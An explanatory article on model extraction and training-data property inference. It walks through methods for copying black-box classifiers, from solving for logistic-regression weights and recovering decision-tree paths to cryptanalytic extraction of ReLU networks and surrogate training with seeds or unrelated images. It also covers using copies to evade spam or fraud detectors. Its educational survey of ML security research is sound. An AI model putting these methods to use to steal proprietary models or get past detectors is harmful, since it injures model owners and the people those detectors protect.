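# Copying a black-box classifier from its outputs, and inferring what it was trained on

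## What copying a model through its answers means

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a working copy of a machine learning model without being able to look inside it. The copier sends the model inputs, collects its answers and trains a second model to give the same answers. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) counted 97 papers with methods for copying a model's behaviour, almost half of them for image classifiers. Researchers in a neighbouring field instead use a deployed model to find out what data its owner trained it on. The two fields share some techniques and many terms.

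### A loan classifier behind a web form

A bank might decide on small loans with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. The bank starts with a training set of, say, 20,000 past customers' records. Each record lists the customer's income, existing debts and years in their current job, and is labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, to match its outputs to those labels as closely as it can. The bank then puts the trained classifier behind a web form.

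An applicant types in some figures and gets back a label. The form may also show confidence values, the probabilities the classifier gives to each possible label, such as 0.92 for "repaid" and 0.08 for "defaulted". The label is the category with the highest value, so it carries much less information. Two applicants with values of 0.92 and 0.51 for "repaid" both get that label, and someone who sees only labels cannot tell them apart.

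Anyone who can fill in the form has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. The bank's engineers have white-box access, which means they have the model itself, including its parameters. The bank's classifier is the target model, the model someone tries to copy or learn about. The query budget is the number of inputs the copier may send to the target model, and fees or rate limits usually keep it small.

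A user meant to see only a classifier's answers can sometimes get the classifier itself. If the bank shipped its classifier inside a phone app, a skilled user might extract it from the program. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) relied on this possibility in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, where they assumed complete access to the classifiers they studied. One was a speech recogniser whose parameters revealed the accents of the speakers it was trained on.

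### Right answers and the same answers

A surrogate model, which many papers call a substitute, is one that the copier trains on the target's answers so that it behaves like the target. It can be scored on accuracy, which is how often it gives the correct label, or on fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. An example with ten loan applicants shows how much the two scores can differ.

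| Applicant | What happened | Target's label | Surrogate's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | repaid | repaid |
| 2 | repaid | repaid | repaid |
| 3 | repaid | repaid | repaid |
| 4 | repaid | defaulted | repaid |
| 5 | repaid | defaulted | repaid |
| 6 | defaulted | defaulted | repaid |
| 7 | defaulted | defaulted | defaulted |
| 8 | defaulted | defaulted | defaulted |
| 9 | defaulted | repaid | defaulted |
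| 10 | defaulted | repaid | defaulted |

The target is right about six applicants and the surrogate about nine, so their accuracies are 60% and 90%. But they agree on only five (applicants 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8), so the surrogate's fidelity is 50%, which is what a coin toss would score on average. The surrogate is useless as a copy of the target, even though it would be the better lending tool.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) organised the field around this pair of goals in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, and *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) still uses their distinction. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the goals conflict whenever the target makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to repeat them. Mistakes also turn out to be harder to copy than correct answers. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) splits fidelity into the share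 of the target's correct answers that the surrogate reproduces and the share of the target's errors that it reproduces. In the table, those shares are five out of six and none out of four. In that paper's experiments, fidelity never rose above the target's accuracy, and of two targets with the same architecture, the more accurate one was easier to copy. These are findings about surrogates that learn from examples, not mathematical limits, since a perfect copy of a bad model has a fidelity of 100%.

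Fidelity also depends on which inputs are compared. A surrogate may match the bank's classifier on ordinary applicants but disagree with it on a 19-year-old with an income of two million. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore measures agreement both on realistic test inputs and on inputs drawn evenly from everything the target would accept. (The paper calls this "extraction accuracy", which is fidelity in the terms used here.) Agreement on every possible input is functional equivalence, and Jagielski and colleagues explain why this is the most anyone with black-box access can achieve. In a common type of neural network, doubling all the numbers feeding into a unit and halving those leading out of it leaves the outputs exactly the same. Many different sets of parameters therefore give identical outputs, and querying the classifier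 cannot reveal which set the owner has.

### A copy, or a fact about the data

To copy the bank's classifier, someone submits a few thousand loan applications, real or invented. She stores each application with the label or confidence values the classifier returns, then trains her own model on these pairs. She may do this without learning anything about the bank's 20,000 customers.

Suppose instead that she wants to know whether most of those customers were men. Ateniese and colleagues laid out a procedure for questions of this kind:

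1. Assemble many data sets of loan records, some with a majority of men and some without.
2. Train one classifier on each data set. These are shadow models, which the investigator trains on data of known make-up to learn how make-up shows in a model.
3. Describe each shadow model by a list of numbers drawn from its parameters, and attach the label "mostly men" or "not mostly men".
4. Train a meta-classifier on these descriptions, that is, a classifier whose inputs are other models, or their outputs, and whose answer is a fact about their training data.
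5. Describe the target in the same way, feed that description to the meta-classifier, and read off the answer.

The result is one statement about the bank's records, and the investigator never holds a copy of the bank's classifier. She trains the shadow models on data she has put together, using that data's own labels rather than the target's answers. They are easy to mistake for surrogates because she trains both herself.

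| | Training a surrogate | Training a meta-classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Inputs of the copier's choice and the target's answers to them | Data sets of known make-up, the shadow models they yield, and the target's parameters or outputs |
| What comes out | A model that behaves like the target | A fact about the target's training data |
| Access to the target | Black-box | White-box in the 2013 version, black-box in some later ones |

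Step 3, as Ateniese and colleagues wrote it, requires white-box access because it uses the target's parameters. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) also describes a black-box version, in which the meta-classifier works from the models' outputs. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) builds such a version, in which the investigator queries every shadow model, concatenates each model's outputs and trains the meta-classifier on the results. Success with parameters isn't evidence that the attack would work with outputs, which contain much less information. Training the shadow models also takes a lot of computing. For the white-box attack in *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), the researchers trained 1,000 models for each of the two possible make-ups they wanted to distinguish.

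Property inference, also called distribution inference, means inferring a statistic of the whole training set, such as the share of women. Membership inference is the narrower task of inferring whether a particular record or person was in the training set. The difference matters a lot to a customer of the bank. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) rates the privacy risk of property inference as insignificant, because the result concerns a data set and no identifiable person. Ateniese and colleagues wrote that they were after the trade secret of what makes one product better than another, and that privacy leaks did not interest them.

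Current reference works treat copying a model and inferring its training data as separate attacks. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists model extraction separately from property inference. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) puts attacks that yield a model and attacks that yield data in different classes. An investigator can combine the two by copying the target and then examining the copy.

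### Why people copy models

The most obvious motive for copying a model is to avoid paying for its predictions. Tramèr and colleagues report that in 2016 Google let model owners charge for predictions, at a minimum of 50 cents per 1,000 queries. A customer with ten million cases a year would have paid at least $5,000 annually. Once the customer has trained a surrogate, its predictions are free, so copying saves money only if it takes fewer queries than the customer would otherwise buy.

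Besides fees, a competitor can save the cost of developing a model. Jagielski and colleagues cite a language model of 340 million parameters whose training run took $61,000 worth of hardware time, and add that the search for a good design often costs more than the final run. Collecting and labelling the data adds to the cost. A rival lender who trains on the bank's answers gets the benefit of 20,000 repayment histories without having lent any money. She wants her copy to be accurate, since repeating the bank's errors would lose her money too.

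Others copy a model to attack it. The copier can see the surrogate's parameters, so she can use white-box methods on it that she can't use on the target. A fraudster could use the copy to find the smallest change in an application's figures that turns a refusal into an approval, and then send the bank a single doctored application. Tramèr and colleagues name spam and malware detection as settings where this matters, and *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists gathering information about training data as another possible next step. For these attacks, the copy's fidelity to the target matters more than its accuracy, especially near the line between approval and refusal.

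Auditors can use the same technique. A consumer group that suspects the bank of treating some applicants worse than others could train a surrogate and study it without the bank's cooperation and without submitting thousands more applications. The surrogate has to reproduce the bank's mistakes, because the audit is meant to find them.

High fidelity guarantees less for this purpose than it seems to. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied a neural network that predicts from US census survey data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then made thousands of variants of the surrogate by randomly switching off a small share of its units. Agreement with the target stayed mostly above 85% under both copying methods. Yet even with very few units off, when fidelity was highest, at least one variant gave 8 to 10% of people a different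 prediction from the reference surrogate. Measures of fairness between white and Black people also differed between variants. The variants all came from one surrogate per copying method, so the experiment does not measure how much independent copies would differ. Still, an auditor who finds a disparity in a copy would do well to send some of the same cases to the bank's own form before publishing.

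### Origins before 2016

The idea of learning a rule by asking about it predates web services. In 1984 Leslie Valiant described mathematically how a learner could use random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a nearly correct rule. In Dana Angluin's 1988 work on queries, the learner can choose its own examples. It makes a membership query by picking any input and asking whether the rule covers it, which is equivalent to black-box access with labels only. Someone copying a classifier queries a real system in place of the truthful oracle that theorists assumed in order to study what learners can do.

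Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, applied membership queries to spam filters. Their filters were linear classifiers, which give each feature of a message a weight and block the message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. For features that can take any numerical value, the attack starts from one blocked message and one that gets through. The attacker changes the blocked message into the other one feature at a time until the verdict flips. The last feature she changed must have a nonzero weight, so she tunes it until the message sits almost exactly on the threshold. Then she moves every other feature in turn and measures how far it must move to flip the verdict. The shorter the distance, the larger the weight. Lowd and Meek proved that this recovers all the weights, relative to the weight of the first feature she tuned, to any desired precision, and that the number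 of queries grows only polynomially.

Features that are either present or absent, like words in an email, are harder. Finding out whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. But a spammer doesn't need the weights, only a message that gets through with few changes, and Lowd and Meek gave an algorithm that never makes more than twice the minimum number of changes. They tried it on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, and more than half of the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum. With a 23,000-word dictionary, though, the median run took 261,000 queries against one type of filter and 119,000 against the other. Between 16 and 28% of runs, depending on the filter, failed at the outset because no change of words in the body of the email flipped the verdict. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing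 Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to a wider family of classifiers and showed that near-optimal evasion does not require reconstructing the boundary between blocked and accepted inputs, so evading a model can be easier than copying it.

Training one model on another's answers has a separate, benign origin. In 2006 Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil wanted to shrink models that took too much computing power to run. They passed unlabelled data through a large group of models, recorded the scores and trained one small network on them. Ba and Caruana recount in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014) that the small network was often just as accurate with a thousandth of the parameters. Their own speech experiments showed that, surprisingly, a small network can learn better from another model's answers than from the true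 labels. A shallow network trained on the true labels got 23.1% of speech sounds wrong, while one of about the same size trained on the outputs of a stronger group of networks got 21.6% wrong.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its present name, distillation, and an explanation of why it works. A classifier that correctly labels a picture of a BMW also assigns tiny probabilities to "garbage truck" and "carrot", with "garbage truck" many times more probable than "carrot". Such ratios show how the model generalises, but the probabilities are too small to have much effect on the copy's training. Dividing the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities, makes the small probabilities larger. For example, raw scores of 4 and 0 give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1,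 and 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 4.

On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, the images used to train the small network to match the large one included no 3s. After one parameter was tuned on the test images themselves, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

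Someone copying the bank's classifier can use this method without the bank's help if the form shows precise confidence values. Raising each value to the power of one over the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the same softened probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues note that distillation normally assumes white-box access to the larger model and access to the original training data, but that variants needing only a finished model's outputs can also be used to steal a model. The remaining difference is whether the model's developer permits the copying, and people now call both distillation, including campaigns to copy commercial language models against their developers' wishes.

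## Solving for a simple model's parameters

Some classifiers are so simple that a few dozen outputs determine all their parameters. Someone copying such a model can write each output as an equation and solve for the parameters instead of training a copy.

### One equation per query

Suppose the bank's loan classifier is a logistic regression, a common type of classifier for two categories. It takes d features of an applicant, such as income and existing debts. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias, which gives a score z:

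z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd + b

It then converts the score into a confidence value p for "repaid", which always lies between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A higher score always gives a higher p, so anyone who sees p can recover the score with z = ln(p / (1 − p)). The copier chose the features, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the bias, and each query gives her one linear equation in them. She can solve for all of them with d + 1 independent equations, meaning that none follows from the others. With fewer, infinitely many sets of parameters fit the answers. Three applications that differ only in income are not independent, because the third score follows from the other two, and she cannot use them to separate the effect of debts from the bias.

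Take a target with two features, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. Three queries are enough:

| Query | Score z | Confidence value p | p to two decimals | Score recovered from the rounded p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6225 | 0.62 | 0.490 |
| (1, 0) | 2.5 | 0.9241 | 0.92 | 2.442 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.3775 | 0.38 | −0.490 |

The query (0, 0) multiplies both weights by zero, so its score is the bias, 0.5. The score for (1, 0) is the first weight plus the bias, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Likewise, the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

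If the target rounds its confidence values to two decimals, the same steps give a bias of about 0.49 and weights of about 1.95 and −0.98. All three shrink by nearly the same proportion, so the line between the two labels hardly moves, from x2 = 2·x1 + 0.5 in the target to x2 = 1.994·x1 + 0.5 in the copy. Rounding causes larger errors where the target is nearly certain. It shifts the recovered score by at most 0.02 when the confidence value is close to 0.5, but by as much as 0.7 when it is close to 0.99. The query (3, 0) has a confidence value of 0.9985, which rounds to 1.00 and yields no equation. A copier who gets rounded values would do best to query only inputs that the target is unsure about.

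Tramèr and colleagues tried the method with unrounded confidence values on six logistic regressions they trained on public or synthetic data. Each copy gave the same label as its target on every input tested, and the confidence values differed by less than one part in a billion. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost under 10 cents on Google's service. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so the copier would need no more of them if the bank had trained its classifier on two million customers instead of 20,000.

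### More categories and a small neural network

With c categories, the classifier has a separate set of weights and a separate bias for each, so there are c(d + 1) unknowns. Each query now returns c confidence values, which give c equations. These equations are not linear and no formula solves them, so Tramèr and colleagues searched for the solution numerically, adjusting the copy's parameters until its confidence values matched the target's on all the queries. This is close to ordinary training, except that the copier knows the exact form of the target, so a perfect match exists. For this type of model, the search also cannot get stuck on a poor fit.

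One of their targets predicted a person's race from US census records, with five categories and 530 unknowns. With 265 queries the copy agreed with it on 99.96% of test inputs, and with 530 queries on all of them. A neural network trained on the same records was harder. It had one layer of 20 units between its inputs and its outputs, and 2,225 unknowns:

| Queries | Agreement on test inputs | Agreement on inputs drawn evenly from all possible ones |
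|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

When the target is a neural network, the search can end at parameters that fit its answers fairly well but are not equivalent to its own, so extra equations help. Tramèr and colleagues also used this method to copy a face recogniser closely enough to reconstruct faces from its training set.

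Knowing what type of model the target is helps a lot. When the researchers copied the 530-parameter census classifier with a neural network of 111,005 parameters, they used ten times as many queries and got only 99.5% agreement.

Rounding the outputs of multiclass models to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack, and BigML, a prediction service, already rounded to five. Rounding to three or two decimals weakened the attack, but the copies were still far better than those made from labels alone, so a service would have to round coarsely to deter copying.

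### Finding the paths through a decision tree

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is above 24,000, until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and confidence value. A tree has no smooth formula to solve, so Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value to identify the leaf.

Suppose the tree labels an applicant with an income of 30,000 "repaid", with a confidence value of 0.873. The copier changes only the income, to 0, and the value becomes 0.641, so the tree must test income. She then tries 15,000, 22,500 and 26,250, each time halving the range that contains the threshold. After about 15 queries she knows the threshold to the nearest unit of currency. For a feature with a fixed list of options, such as type of job, she tries each option. Once she has done this for every feature, she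 knows all the conditions for reaching that leaf, and she also has inputs that lead to other leaves. She repeats the search from each new leaf until she finds no more.

The method goes wrong when two leaves share a label and a confidence value, because the output stays the same when a query moves from one leaf to the other. A tree that predicted how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and confidence, and the copy agreed with it on 86% of uniformly drawn inputs.

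BigML's interface let the copier avoid this problem by accepting inputs with features left blank. When the tree reached a test on a blank feature, it stopped and returned the value stored at that point. The copier can therefore start with a blank input, which stops at the first test, and fill in one feature at a time. The feature that changes the answer is the one the tree tests first. She then works down the tree in the same way. The researchers used this method to copy the steak tree perfectly in 4,013 queries. For a tree of 318 leaves trained on US tax data, using blanks cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. Of the eight public trees they tried, they copied five perfectly and the other three with at least 99.6% agreement.

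Rounding defends better against this attack than against equation solving, because it makes more leaves look alike. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on some of the trees. It did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

### Tests on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues ran most of these experiments on their own computers, but they also attacked models hosted by two commercial services. They had trained all of these hosted models in their own accounts, and they informed the companies in February 2016. All the copies matched their targets on every input tested.

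| Service | Target | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Two categories of synthetic points | 278 | 28 seconds |
| Amazon | Three species of iris | 644 | 68 seconds |
| Amazon | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | High or low income, from census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree for credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |

The most expensive Amazon attack cost 15 cents. The researchers set up the tree on BigML as a paid model in one account and copied it using another.

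By default, Amazon's service split each numerical feature into ranges containing equal numbers of training records and gave each range its own weight. The researchers first had to find the edges of the ranges by searching for values at which the output jumped. Leaving features blank also helped, because Amazon treated a missing feature as zero, so a query with only one feature filled in isolated the weights for that feature. The documentation left out some of these details, so the researchers built a copy for each guess and kept the guess whose copy matched the original.

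The tests show that both interfaces returned enough information to copy these types of model exactly, but not that anyone had copied a paying customer's model.

### When the target returns only labels

If the classifier returns only labels, each query gives the copier an inequality instead of the equation she would get from a confidence value. In the worked example, the label for (0, 0) shows only that the bias is positive. To get an equation, she has to find an input on the line between the two labels, where the score is zero, as Lowd and Meek did with spam filters. Along the first feature, the label flips at −0.25, so the first weight is four times the bias. Along the second, it flips at 0.5, so the second weight is minus twice the bias. Each search takes about ten queries for a precision of 0.001, so she needs about two dozen queries instead of three. She still can't tell whether the bias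 is 0.5 or 5, because multiplying all the parameters by ten changes no label. Her copy will therefore give the right labels but may give the wrong confidence values.

On the real data sets, Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 on average for more than 99% agreement by training a copy on the labels and repeatedly querying inputs that the copy was unsure about. For targets with more than two categories, they needed 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 at most for over 99.9% agreement, about 100 times as many as with confidence values. For small neural networks, an average of 108,200 queries gave 99.2% agreement on test inputs, and choosing the queries strategically hardly helped. They did not try to copy decision trees from labels alone.

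A hundredfold increase in queries is a weak defence, because 65,000 queries would have cost $32.50 at Google's minimum price. That might deter a customer who only wants cheaper predictions, but hardly a fraudster who wants to get past a detector.

### Recovering the weights of larger networks

The numerical search that worked on a 20-unit network becomes unreliable as networks grow. Cryptographers have since found a way to recover the weights of larger networks directly. Most of their work is on layered networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum plus a bias, like the score z, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the input moves along a straight line, the network's output changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, and then the rate changes abruptly.

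Suppose one unit has the weights 2 and −1 and the bias 0.5 from the earlier example, and the network multiplies its output by 3 before adding it to the rest. This unit switches at (−0.25, 0), which the copier finds by looking for a kink in the network's output. She then measures the slope just before and just after the kink. The slope jumps by 3 × 2 = 6 along the first feature and by 3 × 1 = 3 along the second, so the first weight must be twice the size of the second. The other units don't affect these jumps because their slopes are the same on both sides of the kink. If she moves along both features at once, the slope jumps by 3. It would jump by 9 if the two weights had the same sign, so they must have opposite signs.

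The copier can't tell from the kink whether the weights are in the proportion (2, −1) or (−2, 1), that is, on which side of the kink the unit is active, because the other units contribute slopes on both sides. Once she has determined this for every unit in the first layer, she can calculate that layer's outputs and repeat the procedure for the next layer.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. The copy's output differs from the original's by less than one ten-millionth on any input. They assumed that the copier knows the network's layout, can submit any numbers as input and receives the raw output to 64-bit precision, a level of access that few services offer.

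Depth was the main obstacle. In the 2020 attack, working out which side of its boundary each unit is active on could take time that doubled with every added unit. Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed that bottleneck in 2024. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) traces many of the remaining failures to gaps in the method, not to a lack of computing power. In deep networks, for example, the copier's equations are often not independent, so solving them gives the wrong weights. Fixing these problems lets the attack run from start to finish on much deeper networks.

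### Is label-only recovery efficient?

Labels alone don't reveal the kinks, because the label may be "dog" on both sides. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) gets the same information from the boundary between two labels. The boundary consists of flat pieces and bends wherever it crosses a point at which a unit switches. The copier follows the boundary, collects the bends and works out which of them belong to the same unit. Earlier label-only attacks could handle at most four units.

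The paper's main claim is that this takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size rather than doubling with each added unit. As evidence, Carlini and colleagues recovered the 935,370 parameters of an image classifier with 832 units in four hidden layers. They did not run a full black-box attack, which they left to future work. They computed slopes from the network's own parameters to save time, and they assumed for each layer that the copier had already recovered the earlier ones perfectly. They also left out the time needed to sort about a million bends by unit, which they estimated at weeks.

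In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute the claim that the attack is polynomial. The attack can recover a unit only if the copier finds inputs on both sides of its switching point, and some units are almost always on. In 20-layer networks trained on images of digits and clothes, they found units whose chance of switching shrank exponentially with depth, so the number of queries needed to recover them grows exponentially. Missing a unit that is always off does not matter, because it contributes nothing. But if the copier misses a unit that is always on, the weights she recovers for the next layer are slightly wrong, and collecting more bends does not remove the error.

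The objection is sound but limited in scope. Carlini and colleagues had acknowledged that their attack could fail in extreme cases, but thought these unlikely in normally trained networks. Ito and colleagues found such cases in trained networks, though these were much deeper than the network with four hidden layers. They measured only one attack, so their results do not prove that every label-only attack must be slow. To work around the problem, they infer the combined effect of an always-on unit from bends caused by the next layer. The resulting copy may have different parameters, but it gives the same answers as long as the unit stays on.

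*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) presented the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. Carlini and colleagues had by then added a black-box demonstration, but on an artificial network whose weights they had chosen to have a convenient structure. Ito, Miura and Todo copied networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, and the copies agreed with their targets on 98.5 to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. Real images might switch on units that noise rarely does.

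Copying the networks with four hidden layers, which have about 13,500 parameters, took about 5.3 billion queries, or nearly 400,000 per parameter. The 2020 attack on raw outputs needed about 30 per parameter. Copying the networks with six hidden layers took over 100 billion queries. Amazon's service needed about a tenth of a second per query in 2016, and at that speed 5.3 billion queries sent one after another would take 17 years. The theory for very deep networks is unsettled, but in practice returning only labels is a far stronger obstacle to this kind of copying than it was to copying a logistic regression.

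### Which networks the attacks now cover

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the published attacks, which now cover convolutional networks, the standard design for images, as well as fully connected networks. In a fully connected network, every unit receives the output of the whole previous layer. A convolutional unit receives only a small patch of the image, and pooling then condenses neighbouring outputs into their average or maximum. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes label-only attacks on maximum pooling as an open problem until then, and Liu and colleagues used its method for that case.

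| Type of network | Target returns raw outputs | Target returns labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ReLU | Yes, including deep networks | Yes, from start to finish on small trained networks |
| Fully connected, other kinds of unit | Yes, for several kinds | None listed |
| Convolutional, average pooling | Yes | Yes |
| Convolutional, maximum pooling | Yes | Yes |

Liu and colleagues also drop the assumption that the copier knows a convolutional network's layout. The weights the copier recovers for a convolutional unit are zero outside its patch, so the positions of the nonzero weights reveal the patches' size and spacing. They recovered the layout of every network they tested, with either kind of output, but the networks were small, with two or three convolutional layers. One attack, on a network that returned raw outputs, took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes.

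## Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Weight recovery has so far worked only on fairly small networks. Anyone copying a larger one has to settle for a surrogate whose answers match the target's most of the time. They can train it without knowing the target's design, but they need inputs to send to the target, and much of the research since 2016 has been about where to get them.

### The training loop

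The copier works in rounds:

1. Choose a batch of inputs.
2. Send them to the target and store its answers.
3. Train the surrogate on all the inputs and answers collected so far.
4. Measure the surrogate's fidelity on fresh inputs.
5. Use the surrogate to help choose the next batch, and repeat until the query budget runs out.

Some methods skip the last step and send everything at once.

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far the surrogate's output is from the target's. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For an input with c possible labels, it is

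loss = −(t1·ln s1 + t2·ln s2 + … + tc·ln sc)

where t1 to tc are the target's confidence values and s1 to sc are the surrogate's. The training algorithm works out how a small change in each of the surrogate's parameters would affect the average loss. It then changes them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and does this thousands of times.

Suppose the bank's classifier gives an applicant 0.92 for "repaid" and 0.08 for "defaulted", while the surrogate gives 0.80 and 0.20. The cross-entropy loss is 0.334. The loss is lowest, at 0.279, when the surrogate also gives 0.92 and 0.08, so training moves the surrogate's outputs towards the target's.

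If the form returns only the label, the copier has to treat it as a confidence value of 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "defaulted". The formula reduces to −ln 0.80, or 0.223, and the loss keeps falling until the surrogate is certain. An applicant the target scores at only 0.51 pulls the surrogate towards certainty in the same way. The surrogate can learn that this applicant is borderline only from similar applicants whom the target labels "defaulted", and finding those takes more queries.

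The difference between labels and confidence values grows with the number of categories. With ten categories, a label identifies only one of them, while the confidence values give the surrogate nine independent numbers to match, since all ten add up to 1. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on three image classifiers. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 10,000 queries produced a surrogate with a fidelity of 64% from labels and 77% from confidence values. For a classifier of traffic signs, the figures were 73% and 87%. Reaching the higher figures with labels alone took 25,000 to 30,000 queries, or about three times as many. Tramèr and colleagues found a factor of 50 to 100 for simple models, though their copies had to be almost exact.

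The fidelity check needs fresh inputs because a surrogate can memorise the answers it was trained on. Pal and colleagues set aside a fifth of the query budget to check the surrogate during training. But they calculated their published fidelity figures on the target's own test data, which a real copier wouldn't have. A copier's own estimate could be misleading if the inputs she sends differ from those the target normally receives.

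### Growing queries from a few seeds

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted to fool a classifier, not to replace it. They assumed a copier who sees only labels and has only a handful of suitable inputs. Their method turns these seeds into thousands of queries:

1. Collect the seeds, for example ten handwritten examples of each digit.
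2. Get the target's labels for them and train a first surrogate.
3. For every pixel of every image, calculate whether brightening it would raise or lower the surrogate's confidence in the label that the target gave.
4. Make a new image by shifting each pixel a fixed step, up where brightening raises that confidence and down where it lowers it.
5. Add the new images to the old ones, get the target's labels for them, retrain the surrogate and return to step 3.

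Step 3 needs no queries because it uses the surrogate's parameters, which the copier has. The copier aims to collect more answers in the directions in which the output changes fastest, because a few seeds give little information about them.

Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds. To save queries, the copier can make new images from only a fixed number of randomly chosen ones in the later rounds. If the set doubles three times and then grows by 400 in each of three more rounds, the total is 2,000.

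The researchers tested this on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on customers' data and returned only labels. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from a public collection, and the service built a network that was 95% accurate but whose design they could not see. A surrogate that started from 150 digits in the same collection reached 81% accuracy, and one that started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad reached 67%.

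An attacker who wants to fool a classifier can manage with a much cruder copy than a competitor would need. A copy that misreads every third digit is useless to a customer who wants free predictions, but it can still help an attacker. Images altered to fool the surrogates also fooled MetaMind's network 84% of the time with the better surrogate and 79% with the worse one. The method succeeded 96% of the time against classifiers hosted by Amazon and 89% against those hosted by Google. In a test on traffic signs, a surrogate with 60% accuracy was at least as useful for fooling the target as surrogates with 71%.

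The method copies harder classifiers poorly. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) used it with 100 seeds to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 92% accurate. The surrogate was 25% accurate, compared with 10% for random guessing. They attribute the low accuracy partly to the queries, which all resemble the seeds used to generate them.

### Querying with unrelated photographs

A copier without any seeds can use unrelated pictures. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, assumed that she knows neither the target's training data nor what its categories mean. She sends the target photographs from a large public collection and trains the surrogate on the confidence values that come back. She saves effort by starting from a network already trained on public photographs.

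Pictures of cars and furniture can help to copy a classifier of bird species. The classifier has to divide its confidence among the species whatever the picture shows, and how it does so probably depends on shapes and colours that also matter for recognising birds. Similarly, in an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a small network learned to recognise 3s from a larger network's answers about other digits.

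Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack with 100,000 images from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They tried it on five targets:

| Target | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, 256 kinds | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Birds, 200 species | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Traffic signs, 43 types | 98.1% | 94.8% |
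| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| Eye disease in retina scans, 5 classes | 71.1% | 53.5% |

The results for objects and birds are close to the original ones. The target's categories don't have to overlap with ImageNet's. The copies of the bird and traffic-sign classifiers both work well, although only 1% of the bird species and none of the traffic signs are ImageNet categories. The copy of the retina classifier is the weakest.

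Orekondy and colleagues estimated that a reasonable copy of a commercial image analysis service could cost as little as $30. Their method remains a standard test, and Baltz and colleagues used it in 2026.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried to use the query budget more efficiently with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards. The algorithm samples images from different ImageNet categories and learns to favour the categories that bring the highest rewards. A reward might be high, for instance, when the surrogate's answer is still far from the target's. This saved queries in some settings, but it requires images that people have already sorted into categories.

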